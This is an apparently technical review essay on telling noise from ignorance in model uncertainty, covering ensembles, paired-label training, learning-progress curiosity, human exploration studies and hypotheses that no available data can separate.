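An ensemble can underestimate mutual information because it has too few members. When models differ only slightly, M independent draws from the posterior capture on average about (M − 1)/M of the mutual information, which is half for two members and 90% for ten. This shortfall is easy to correct. Missing hypotheses are a worse problem. If a hypothesis has 5% of the posterior, five draws all miss it 77% of the time, and ten draws miss it 60% of the time. The members could then agree completely on a claim that has a 5% chance of being false.

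Another cause is overconfidence, which makes the noise estimate too low, as when networks memorise noisy labels. Consistent with this, Wimmer and colleagues found that giving each network more capacity lowered the noise estimate considerably.

An ensemble can also mistake ignorance for noise. In one experiment, classifiers trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones were shown random polygons. They had never seen such shapes, so the added uncertainty should have been classed as ignorance. The approximate posterior attributed nearly all of it to ignorance, but the ensemble attributed a good part of it to noise. An agent that used this ensemble to guide exploration would undervalue the inputs it knows least about.

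One of their complaints is less worrying for an agent that needs to ignore noise. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, the noise estimate rose, but the ignorance estimate usually stayed low and almost constant. They had expected ignorance to rise somewhat, because the boundaries between classes become harder to learn. A steady ignorance estimate is mostly desirable for such an agent, and it is consistent with the label-noise experiments of de Jong and colleagues.

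### Variance and sets of probabilities

Sale and colleagues respond to these objections by replacing entropy with variance. They treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. If p is the probability that a model gives to the label, the total variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p̄ is the average of p over the models. The first term on the right is the noise and the second is the ignorance. Summing over the labels gives an overall score, but an agent can also inspect one label at a time. In a medical scan, for example, a doctor could see which diagnosis has a large ignorance term and collect more examples of it.

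For the lamp, the two measures of ignorance compare as follows:

| Belief about the probability of red | Mutual information | Variance, both colours added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.17 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 bits | 0.027 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.4 | 0.068 bits | 0.027 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

With variance as the measure, the score no longer changes when a belief shifts without getting wider. The score is still highest, though, for an agent that knows the lamp always shows the same colour but not which colour, so variance doesn't answer the main objection. Sale and colleagues note that statisticians dispute whether an evenly spread belief should count as maximum ignorance.

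Variance and mutual information performed about equally well in tests by Sale and colleagues, who trained five networks on one image collection and checked whether measured ignorance was higher for images from another. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, variance ranked a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one 76.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for mutual information. For networks trained on clothing pictures and tested on handwritten digits, the figures were 88.2% and 89.5%. These tests didn't vary the noise, but de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet test did, and it found that variance between models tracked the noise much more closely than mutual information did. An agent that switches to variance might therefore lose some of its protection against noise.

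Wimmer and colleagues also suggest replacing the single probability distribution over the models with a set of distributions. Under a single distribution, an agent that knows nothing about the lamp can have the same evenly spread belief as one that knows a factory made equal numbers of lamps of every kind. A set separates the two cases because it lets the first agent say only that the probability of red is somewhere between 0 and 1, without weighting the values in between.

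One way to let data narrow such a range is to add two imaginary pulls of unknown colour to the real ones. After r reds in n pulls, the probability of red then lies between r/(n + 2) and (r + 2)/(n + 2). The width of this range starts at its maximum of 1 before the first pull, then falls to 0.17 after ten pulls and 0.02 after a hundred. The width measures ignorance and doesn't depend on how noisy the lamp is. The noise estimate also becomes a range, from 0 to 1 bit before the first pull and from 0.98 to 1 bit after five reds in ten pulls.

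Sets are harder to work with when there are many labels or the networks are large, and Wimmer and colleagues warn that splitting a set's uncertainty into noise and ignorance isn't necessarily simpler. Sets also don't help a waiting agent with the tank, because the range for the probability that pulling the lever corrodes it would still be 0 to 1 after any number of pulls.

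## Can repeated observations or learning progress separate them better?

Repeated observations can separate noise from ignorance without relying on the models' own estimates, but the agent has to observe the same situation at least twice. Learning progress, the fall in a model's errors over time, doesn't require exact repeats. An agent guided by it avoids pure noise, but also avoids anything it is currently failing to learn.

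### Two tosses of the same coin

Suppose an agent draws coins from a bag, tosses each one once and discards it. The bag holds either only fair coins or equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, which the agent can't tell apart by looking. Both kinds of bag give heads half the time, in random order, so no number of single tosses can show the agent which kind it has. The uncertainty about a fair coin is noise, but anyone who had seen both sides of a trick coin would know how it will land, so the agent's uncertainty about that coin is ignorance.

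An ensemble doesn't help if none of its models can tell the coins apart. After many tosses, they all give heads a probability of about 0.5 for every coin, whichever bag it came from. The models agree, so their mutual information is close to zero.

Tossing each coin twice distinguishes a bag of fair coins from a bag of trick coins. A trick coin always gives the same result twice, but a fair coin gives one head and one tail half the time. A single mixed pair therefore rules out the bag of trick coins. Ten fair coins would all give matching pairs only once in 1,024 attempts, on average.

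The same test works for less extreme coins. Let p be a coin's hidden probability of heads, which can differ from coin to coin. The two tosses of one coin are independent once p is fixed, so the chance of two heads is p². Averaging over the bag gives

P(heads) = average of p

P(both heads) = average of p²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

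variance of p = P(both heads) − P(heads)².

| Coins in the bag | P(heads) | P(both heads) | Variance of p | Chance that two tosses differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| Half at 0.4, half at 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 48% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 32% |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If each coin is tossed twice, half the chance that its two tosses differ is, on average, the mean of p(1 − p), where p is a coin's probability of heads. This is the noise term in Sale and colleagues' variance split. An ensemble calculates noise and ignorance from its members' predictions, but an agent that sees two tosses of each coin can measure both.

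Small differences between coins take many tosses to detect. If the agent knows that heads come up half the time overall and tosses each of N fair coins twice, its estimate of the variance between coins has a standard error of 0.25/√N. It therefore needs about 2,500 coins, or 5,000 tosses, for a variance of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero. Tossing each coin ten times gives 45 different pairs of tosses per coin, so about 56 coins, or 560 tosses, are enough.

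### Replicates and lack of fit

The classical lack-of-fit test uses the same idea with replicates, which are several readings taken under identical conditions. Suppose a dial controls the lamp's average brightness. The agent takes four readings at each of the settings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then fits a straight line to all twenty.

The readings at one setting vary around their own average only because of noise, whatever the true curve looks like. If the line is right, the five averages should also lie about as close to it as this noise allows. The test compares the two distances:

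F = [L / (m − q)] / [E / (n − m)]

E is the sum of the squared distances from each reading to the average at its setting. L is the sum of the squared distances from those averages to the line, counted once per reading. Here there are n = 20 readings, m = 5 settings and q = 2 fitted parameters.

If the true relationship is a straight line, F is usually near 1 and exceeds 3.29 only 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the average brightness is the square of the dial setting and the noise has variance 1. The best-fitting line is then flat, at a brightness of 2, and F is around 20.

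An ensemble of straight lines would miss this, because with enough readings its lines would almost coincide and it would count the remaining squared error of about 3.8 as noise. The replicates show that noise accounts for only 1 of that 3.8. The other 2.8 or so remains because the true curve isn't among the ensemble's hypotheses.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned the two-toss test into a way of training neural networks. Each training example has one input and two independent answers, such as two people's labels for the same picture. The network predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first.

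A network that already knows the probabilities gains nothing from seeing an answer. One that doesn't know them should use the answer it has seen, much as an unprepared student copies from a neighbour. The amount of copying therefore measures ignorance:

variance for answer y = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability the network first gives to y, and p(y | y) is the probability it gives to y again after seeing y once. For a trick coin, the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for a fair coin it gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, as before.

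Johnson and his co-authors prove that if a network's predictions about pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the actual variance of the true probabilities around the prediction, among inputs that the network can't tell apart. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. The proof assumes nothing about the process that generates the answers, but training makes a network only approximately calibrated.

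They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with labels from more than 50 people per picture, which let them compare each network's predictions with the real spread of opinion. They also built a harder version with extra classes and scrambled picture centres. The figures below add up the variance or squared error over all classes. If a method measures epistemic uncertainty correctly, its variance should equal its actual error.

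| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its variance estimate stayed the same. The ensemble had trained on the same pairs of labels, but as separate examples, so the difference came from the pairing and not the amount of data.

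The method also works for text, though less cleanly. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. The model hadn't learned digit 2,506. It assigned a probability of 0.2% to the statement that this digit is spelled "S E V E N", and 2.4% after the statement had appeared once. The ratio of these probabilities, about 0.09, serves as a confidence score, and a low score marks a statement that may well be false. Filtering by this score let through more statements, with fewer errors, than filtering by the statement's probability. A calibrated model's score can't exceed 1, but in rare cases this model's score was 10,000 or more, usually because the first statement was garbled.

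In another experiment, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts. The shortest routes lead over a frozen lake, and a different part of the lake is unsafe in each episode. The experts always know which part, but the model sees it only half the time. When the model can't see the unsafe part, the experts' choice of route looks random, and plain imitation would make it choose a route across the lake at random.

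Each training pair had two expert routes for the same unsafe patch, so one route gave information about the other. With the patch hidden, the model had low confidence in routes over the lake and kept only those around it. With the patch visible, it crossed the lake as the experts did. If the two routes in each pair had come from different episodes, this information would have been missing and the danger would have looked like noise.

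### What more than two labels add

Two labels per input reveal the variance of the hidden probabilities but not their full distribution. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to k labels per input. In their example, a model predicts a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell clear positives from clear negatives. A second doctor's opinion on each scan separates the two cases, because doctors would often disagree about ambiguous scans but agree about clear ones.

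Their predictor outputs a mixture, for example "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". It is higher-order calibrated if that mixture matches how the true probabilities are distributed across all the inputs that receive the same output. They prove that its noise estimate then equals the average real noise of those inputs. Unlike Bayesian guarantees, this result again does not assume that the model class is right.

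The number of repeated labels needed to estimate noise depends on how noise is measured. Two are enough for a measure based on p(1 − p), which has no power of p above p². Entropy needs more because approximating it well takes a polynomial of higher degree.

An existing classifier can be converted after training. The designer sorts its inputs into groups with similar predictions, collects k labels for each input in a held-out sample, and uses the observed mixture in each group as the new prediction. For two classes, two labels per input and an error tolerance of 0.1, about 1,000 inputs per group are enough to guarantee success with 95% probability, even in the worst case. This worst-case figure rises to about 8,200 with ten classes, and to nearly 13 million with ten classes and ten labels per input. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used 5,000 images, half the dataset, for all the groups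 together. Their noise estimates still improved as they increased k, and going beyond two labels helped significantly.

When the model rated its uncertainty about images as mostly ignorance, the images were unusual, such as objects seen from odd angles, but people could easily identify them. The images it rated as uncertain mostly because of noise were largely blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

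### Asking a language model again

A language model can answer the same question any number of times. When a question has several correct answers, varied answers don't necessarily mean that the model is guessing. For such questions, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and others proposed in 2024 to test what a model knows by showing it an answer, asking the question again, and measuring how much its own answer changes.

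The resemblance to pair prediction is misleading because the repeated answers come from the model, not from the world. Unlike two tosses of a coin, which give information about the coin, two samples from a language model give information about the model's predictions, which may be wrong. A network trained on real pairs also learns when an answer it has seen is informative, whereas an ordinary language model may change its answer just because it tends to follow its prompt.

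*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and others on questions with one or several correct answers. It estimated how common each correct answer should be from how often Wikipedia states it. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. It measured a model's ignorance as the divergence between these shares and the model's own. Each score below is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six language models, except for the mutual information, which compares three models with one another in two versions.

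| Method | TriviaQA (one correct answer) | MAQA (often several) | AmbigQA (often several) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking again after showing an answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All three methods work when a question has one correct answer, because a model that spreads its probability over several answers must then be partly wrong. They do little better than chance when several answers are correct. A 50–50 prediction may then be exactly right or badly wrong and, as with single tosses, nothing computed from the prediction alone can show which. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures even indicated less uncertainty for worse predictions, because a confident model had usually missed some of the correct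 answers.

Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia counts only roughly approximate the truth, and nobody has shown that a perfectly trained model would match these counts. Tomov and colleagues reran the tests with randomly altered shares and reached the same conclusion.

When a question has several answers because its wording is unclear, an agent that waits for repeated answers to agree would have the opposite problem and stop too early. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that models tend to pick one reading arbitrarily and answer consistently, and that their uncertainty scores are lower on these questions than on questions they get wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that even combinations of uncertainty measures don't separate noise from ignorance, but that a classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions adds information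 they lack.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for comparing the possible readings of an ambiguous question directly, instead of comparing the answers they lead to. Two readings can lead to the same answer, for instance, and comparing answers would then miss the ambiguity. An agent that can ask the user what they meant doesn't have to treat this kind of uncertainty as noise.

### Rewarding the fall in error

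Where exact repeats aren't available, an agent can seek learning progress instead. For the lamp with noise of variance 1, the expected squared error falls from 2 after the first pull towards 1, so the total reward for learning progress is at most 1, however long the agent keeps pulling. Rewarding prediction error or ensemble disagreement would give the agent far more over 10,000 pulls. In a room where the error starts at 10 and halves with each visit, the agent earns a reward of 5 for the first visit, so it goes there first.

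The fall is hard to measure because the agent sees individual errors, not the expected error. For this lamp, a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.4. To detect that the average has dropped from 1.01 to 1, the agent would need to average about 160,000 errors before the drop and as many after it. A drop is easier to detect with pictures, because the error for one frame is already an average over thousands of pixels.

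### Learning progress monitoring

The method that Hou and colleagues call learning progress monitoring uses two networks. One predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. The other, the error model, predicts how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It acts, observes the result and computes the logarithm of the mean squared error of its prediction.
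2. It stores that figure, with the observation and the action, in a queue of fixed length.
3. It collects the reward g(o, a) − log(error), where g(o, a) is the error model's forecast of the old log error. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
4. After a set number of steps, it retrains the prediction network on all its experience and the error model on the queue. The queue contains only errors from before the update, so the error model always lags one version behind.

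In front of a noisy TV, the old and new errors are equally large on average, so the reward averages zero. The agent doesn't have to estimate the noise variance separately, as it would if it subtracted predicted noise from the error.

Because of the logarithm, halving the error always gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.1 to 0.05. In principle, an agent in a noiseless room could therefore keep receiving rewards as long as its predictions kept improving, even after the improvements had stopped mattering.

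Hou and his co-authors prove a link between this reward r and the information gain about the network's parameters:

r ≥ (information gain) / c, for some positive constant c

They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality only gives an upper bound on the gain. A reward near zero therefore means that the agent has learned almost nothing, but a large reward doesn't prove that it has learned much. They also show that the reward is zero whenever the gain is zero.

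The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong everywhere. It also assumes that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error, and that the updated network fits the data at least as well as the posterior does on average. The old error in the theorem is an average over all parameter settings in the prior, but the algorithm replaces this average with the forecast of a single error model. Random photographs on a TV aren't Gaussian noise of constant strength, so the evidence for the method there comes from experiments.

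### How well it explores

In the MNIST task, where a 1 leads to a random digit, the learning-progress rewards for predictable and random transitions both reached zero after about 150 training steps. With variance subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they differed between the two types of transition.

A larger test used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states and ten runs per method. Learning progress reached 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action showed random photographs, the best result in each case. Without noise, its average works out to about 1,269 states, just behind the 1,276 of a method that rewards states far from those already visited.

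The MountainCar results are less clear-cut. With noise, learning progress leads the ensemble by 6 points, based on only five runs per method. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, that lead is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, while the ensemble's lead of nearly 15 points without noise is more than three times its standard error. So the evidence that the ensemble explores better without noise is stronger than the evidence that learning progress explores better with noise.

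Learning progress had the highest score in four of six tests on three Atari games, each played with and without noise. Its score changed by less than 5% when noise was available. In a test without added noise on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are very rare, learning progress began scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

### Do people follow learning progress?

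In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a version of the noisy-TV problem. Participants chose among four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. The preferences of three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of the fourth were random. After 15 practice guesses per family, everyone made 250 guesses about families they chose themselves.

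Ten's team told roughly half the participants to learn as much as possible for a test. This group made 37% of its guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for people without that instruction. The instruction apparently drew people to the family they were worst at, much as prediction error draws an agent to a noisy TV.

The researchers then modelled each person's choices using recent accuracy and recent progress, the change in accuracy within the last 15 guesses. For more than 70% of people, a model with both measures fitted better than a model with only one. Of those who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where their accuracy was low. People weren't assigned to these strategies, so better learners may have been more likely to follow progress.

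Later studies found the same tendency. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, adults stayed longer with a noisy but learnable sequence while they were making progress on it. The same group found that 102 four-year-olds preferred games that offered progress and novelty, in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024).

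When a familiar task suddenly becomes unpredictable, an agent rewarded for reducing its error gets a negative reward, because its error rises. It then avoids the task just when it has something new to learn. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) therefore recommends rewarding any change in error, up or down. It cites an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task.

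Taking the absolute value of learning progress can bring back the noisy-TV problem, however. When someone guesses at random between two foods, their accuracy differs by about 21 percentage points, on average, between the halves of a 15-guess window. Rises and falls cancel out if they keep their signs, but absolute values turn both into a steady reward for watching noise. Longer windows shrink this reward but delay noticing real changes.

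### Situations that don't repeat and learning that stalls

Many outcomes can be observed only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, since a patient can't go through the same illness twice under the same conditions. An agent can reset a simulator to an earlier state as often as it likes, but in the physical world it usually has to rely on situations that look alike.

Imperfect repeats can make the measured variance too low or too high. With trick coins, if the second toss uses a different coin from the bag half the time, the measured variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the agent mistakes part of its ignorance for noise. With fair coins, if half the time the second result is a copy of the first, as when a second doctor has read the first one's notes, the measured variance rises from 0 to 0.125, and some of the noise is counted as ignorance. An agent that measures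 0.125 can't tell from the pairs alone which of these has happened.

Learning progress has a different limitation, because an agent whose errors have stopped falling can't tell whether it faces noise or a pattern beyond its current ability. Ten and colleagues count it as an advantage that learners who follow progress avoid both random tasks and tasks that are too hard for them. This often is an advantage for an agent with limited time. But if an agent reads the digits of π from a screen and has no way to compute them, its errors never fall, just as they wouldn't with random digits, so an agent that stops when progress stalls gives up on both.

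An agent can separate these two cases by looking twice. Digit 2,506 of π is the same each time, whereas a random digit usually changes. From repeated observations, the agent can learn that it is missing something it could know, but not whether more data would ever let it predict the next digit.

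## When can no available data separate two hypotheses?

No available data can separate two hypotheses that assign the same probability to everything the agent could observe. However much data the agent collects, its relative confidence in them stays the same as before the first observation. An experiment that the agent can't run, or isn't allowed to run, might still separate them, though for some pairs of hypotheses no experiment would.

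### Why the odds never move

Bayes' rule is simplest as a statement about odds, the ratio of two probabilities. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds on the left equal the prior odds on the far right, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. If both hypotheses give the same probability to every possible D, that ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds whatever the agent observes.

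This is why an agent that starts at even odds on the sealed tank stays there. Likewise, an agent that starts 80% sure that pulling the lever corrodes the tank stays 80% sure, and one that starts at 20% stays at 20%. Even if these two watch the same lamp forever, they remain 60 percentage points apart.

Choosing when to pull doesn't help the agent separate the hypotheses, because it can base its choices only on the colours it has seen. Both hypotheses therefore also give the same probability to every combined record of choices and colours.

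Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two hypotheses observationally equivalent if no available data can separate them. An agent could sort all its hypotheses into groups of equivalent ones. Data can shift probability between groups but can't change the relative probabilities of hypotheses within a group.

### How beliefs about the tank can still change

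The agent can still become more or less confident that the tank corrodes, if it believes that certain lamps and certain tanks go together. Suppose a factory makes two types of machine in equal numbers. In one type the lamp is fair and 10% of the tanks corrode. In the other the lamp shows red 80% of the time and 90% of the tanks corrode. Here is what the agent believes if its own lamp is fair:

| | Before any pull | After 10 reds in 20 pulls | After unlimited pulls |
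| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp is fair | 50% | 98.9% | 100% |
| The tank corrodes | 50% | 10.9% | 10% |
| The tank corrodes, given a fair lamp | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The agent can learn from the pulls which type of machine it has, but it relies on the factory's figures for how often the tanks in that type corrode. If those figures are wrong, and half the tanks behind fair lamps corrode, the agent cannot discover the mistake through any number of pulls.

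Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, supplied the language for such cases, which Dawid (1980), in *Conditional Independence for Statistical Operations*, developed into a general calculus. Given the lamp's type, the tank is independent of the data:

P(tank corrodes | lamp type, data) = P(tank corrodes | lamp type)

This is the bottom row of the table. The condition fixes only that row, so the row above it can move.

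A Bayesian can analyse any unidentified model with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to one. But as Poirier (1998) explains in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, some quantity then has exactly the same probabilities before and after the data. In the factory example, that quantity is whether a tank does what is usual for its type. The agent gives this a probability of 90% both at the start and after any number of pulls.

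Statisticians have argued about how much this matters. Florens and Simoni recount Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that unidentifiability causes Bayesians no real difficulty, while San Martín and González (2010) describe a history of controversy and confusion. Lindley was right that the agent always has a posterior to act on. But an agent that waits for the posterior to narrow is worse off, because it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the tank, and even perfect knowledge of the lamp's type would leave 0.47 bits on average.

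The same thing happens with continuous quantities. In an example from Florens and Simoni, each noisy reading depends only on the sum of two unknown numbers, which could be the brightness of the lamp and of stray light from the room. If the agent starts with an independent standard Gaussian belief about each, unlimited readings determine the sum exactly, but the variance for each part falls only from 1 to ½. Two models drawn from this posterior can disagree widely about the lamp, but they differ by the same amount in the opposite direction about the stray light, so they predict the same readings. A prior that requires the two parts to be equal would make both identifiable, but Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification artificial.

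Sometimes the data can only narrow the answer to a range, which statisticians call partial identification. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that even infinite data wouldn't reveal the true value in such cases, though they may help somewhat. Suppose a faulty recorder misses 20% of pulls, and the agent can't tell whether it misses one colour more than the other. If 60% of the recorded pulls are red, then between 48% and 68% of all pulls are red. More pulls would make the estimates of those limits more precise but wouldn't bring the limits closer together.

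### Forecasts merge, but beliefs about causes need not

People who disagree about an untestable cause can come to agree in their predictions of everything they will observe. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this merging of opinions in 1962, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) explains it. If two people start with different priors but agree about which events have probability zero, then as they see the same data, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future observation shrinks to zero with probability 1.

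Suppose two agents give 90% and 10% to the hypothesis that the lamp shows red with probability 0.8, and the rest to the hypothesis that it shows red with probability 0.5. They also give 90% and 10% to the hypothesis that the tank is corroding, and both think the tank and lamp are unrelated. At first they forecast red with probabilities of 77% and 53%. After ten reds in twenty pulls, the gap between their forecasts has shrunk from 24 percentage points to less than 3, but they still differ by 80 points on the tank.

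Two models with these beliefs would soon meet a threshold on their forecasts of the lamp, but never one on the tank.

The condition about zero probabilities matters because someone who is certain that the lamp shows red 80% of the time will go on forecasting 80%, whatever the lamp does. The theorem also doesn't limit how long merging takes. If somebody will open the tank next year, the tank's condition is a future observation, but the agents' forecasts about it need not merge before then.

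Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if different hypotheses always give different probabilities to the data, an agent's posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis. The only possible exceptions lie in a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability zero, but in some models they are a practical concern. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, trace them to sequences of hypotheses that get ever closer to the true distribution but never approach the true density, because their densities oscillate faster and faster around it. Models with infinitely many parameters are flexible enough for this to happen naturally. In a model with finitely many parameters, they argue, someone who knew the truth would have to design the oscillations to fit it.

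### A gauge that two people read differently

Disagreement can last even when the data are relevant to the question. Suppose an engineer fits the tank with a gauge that shows "high" or "low" each day. If the gauge is 70% accurate, it shows "high" on 70% of days if the tank is corroding and on 30% if it is sound. Anyone who knows the accuracy will learn the tank's condition.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, add a little doubt about how to interpret the signal. In a numerical version of their example, Mia is 99% sure that the gauge's accuracy is between 69% and 71%, and Tom is 99% sure that it is between 74% and 76%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%, including those below 50%, at which the gauge is usually wrong. Mia starts with a probability of one third that the tank is corroding,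 and Tom starts with two thirds.

After a great many readings, both know the share r of days on which the gauge shows "high". Two explanations fit this share equally well: either the tank is corroding and the accuracy is r, or the tank is sound and the accuracy is 1 − r. The readings can't separate these, so each person's verdict depends on how plausible they found the two accuracies beforehand:

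posterior odds of corrosion = prior odds × g(r) / g(1 − r)

Here g is the person's prior density for the accuracy. Mia's density is 49.51 between 69% and 71%, and 0.01 everywhere else. If r is 70%, the ratio is 4,951 and she becomes almost certain of corrosion. For Tom, accuracies of 70% and 30% are equally implausible, so the ratio is 1 and he returns to his prior probability of corrosion.

| Share of "high" readings | Mia's probability of corrosion | Tom's probability of corrosion | Gap in percentage points |
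| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 33% | 0.04% | 33 |
| 30% | 0.01% | 67% | 67 |
| 60% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 70% | 99.96% | 67% | 33 |
| 75% | 33% | 99.99% | 67 |

They end up at least about a third apart whatever the gauge readings are, even though their forecasts of the next reading merge. Before the first reading, each is at least 99% sure of learning the truth, and just as sure that the other won't.

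For a while they also seem to agree about the tank. If 70% of readings are "high", both are more than 99% sure of corrosion after 100 readings. Tom's confidence then falls to about 96% after 1,000 readings and 69% after 2,000, because only a long record shows that the gauge is less accurate than he expected. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when the doubt is small enough, beliefs stay close for a long middle period but may later drift apart. An agent that acted as soon as two such models agreed would act during that period.

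Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a "high" reading can count against corrosion, and give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were responding to something else.

A stronger reservation is that the result depends on the form of the doubt. For every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues can construct a vanishingly small doubt that leaves substantial disagreement. But in the families of beliefs they characterise fully, disagreement remains only if the probability of unexpected accuracies falls slowly, as a power of their distance from the expected accuracy. If it falls exponentially, as in a Gaussian, the disagreement shrinks to zero as the doubt does.

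An ensemble can behave like Mia and Tom if its members start from different priors about a sensor. If all its members are drawn from Tom's posterior, and 70% of readings are "high", about two thirds of them will predict that the tank is corroding, however long the record gets.

### Experiments that are off limits or too long

Many hypotheses are inseparable only because of limits on what the agent can do. Suppose that on 40% of days the machine hums and its casing is warm, on 40% it is silent and the casing is cool, on 10% it only hums, and on 10% the casing is only warm. The hum may warm the casing, or the warmth may cause the hum. Both hypotheses fit these frequencies equally well, because each condition is present on half of all days and on 80% of the days when the other is. Watching for longer therefore doesn't change the agent's initial odds between them.

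Heating the casing would separate the two hypotheses. If the hum causes the warmth, the machine will still hum half the time when heated. If the warmth causes the hum, the heated machine will hum 80% of the time. Sixteen hums in twenty trials would favour warmth as the cause by about 47 to 1. But an agent that has no heater, or has orders not to use it, can't run those trials.

Social scientists often face this problem. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of class size and test scores. Suppose pupils in small classes score lower. Small classes may be harmful, or schools may put struggling pupils in them. To draw a conclusion from existing records, a researcher needs some belief about how schools assigned the pupils. Random assignment would remove that need, but a researcher with only the records can't do it.

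An agent's own habits can keep it from getting evidence, just as a prohibition can. Acemoglu and colleagues note that players in repeated games never learn how others would act in situations that never come up, so some superstitions can persist. An agent that never pulls a second lever because it believes the lever is dangerous gets no evidence about whether it is.

Other experiments are possible but take too long. Suppose the probability of red is either 0.5 or 0.5001. Each pull shifts the log odds by only about 0.00000002 nats on average, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take about 230 million pulls, or seven years at one pull per second. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes a similar case as weak identification, in which the posterior is about 1,000 times wider in one direction than reasonable data would leave it. Within any realistic time, a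 weakly identified quantity may be as unsettled as an unidentifiable one, although collecting data faster would help with the first (the lamp) but not the second (the tank).

### Goals inferred from behaviour

When an agent tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does, some hypotheses stay equivalent whatever choices it observes. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two corridors. A common model gives the probability of going left as

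P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

Here d is how much more the person values the left corridor, and b is how closely their choices follow their values. If they go left 73% of the time, b × d is about 1, but their choices don't determine b and d separately. The values could be d = 1 and b = 1, or d = 10 and b = 0.1. They could also be d = −1 and b = −1, in which case the person prefers the right corridor but tends to choose against that preference.

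These models all predict the same behaviour, but the right way to help the person depends on which one is true. An agent that believes d is 1 would keep the left corridor open, and one that believes d is −1 would steer the person to the right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't reliably remove this ambiguity.

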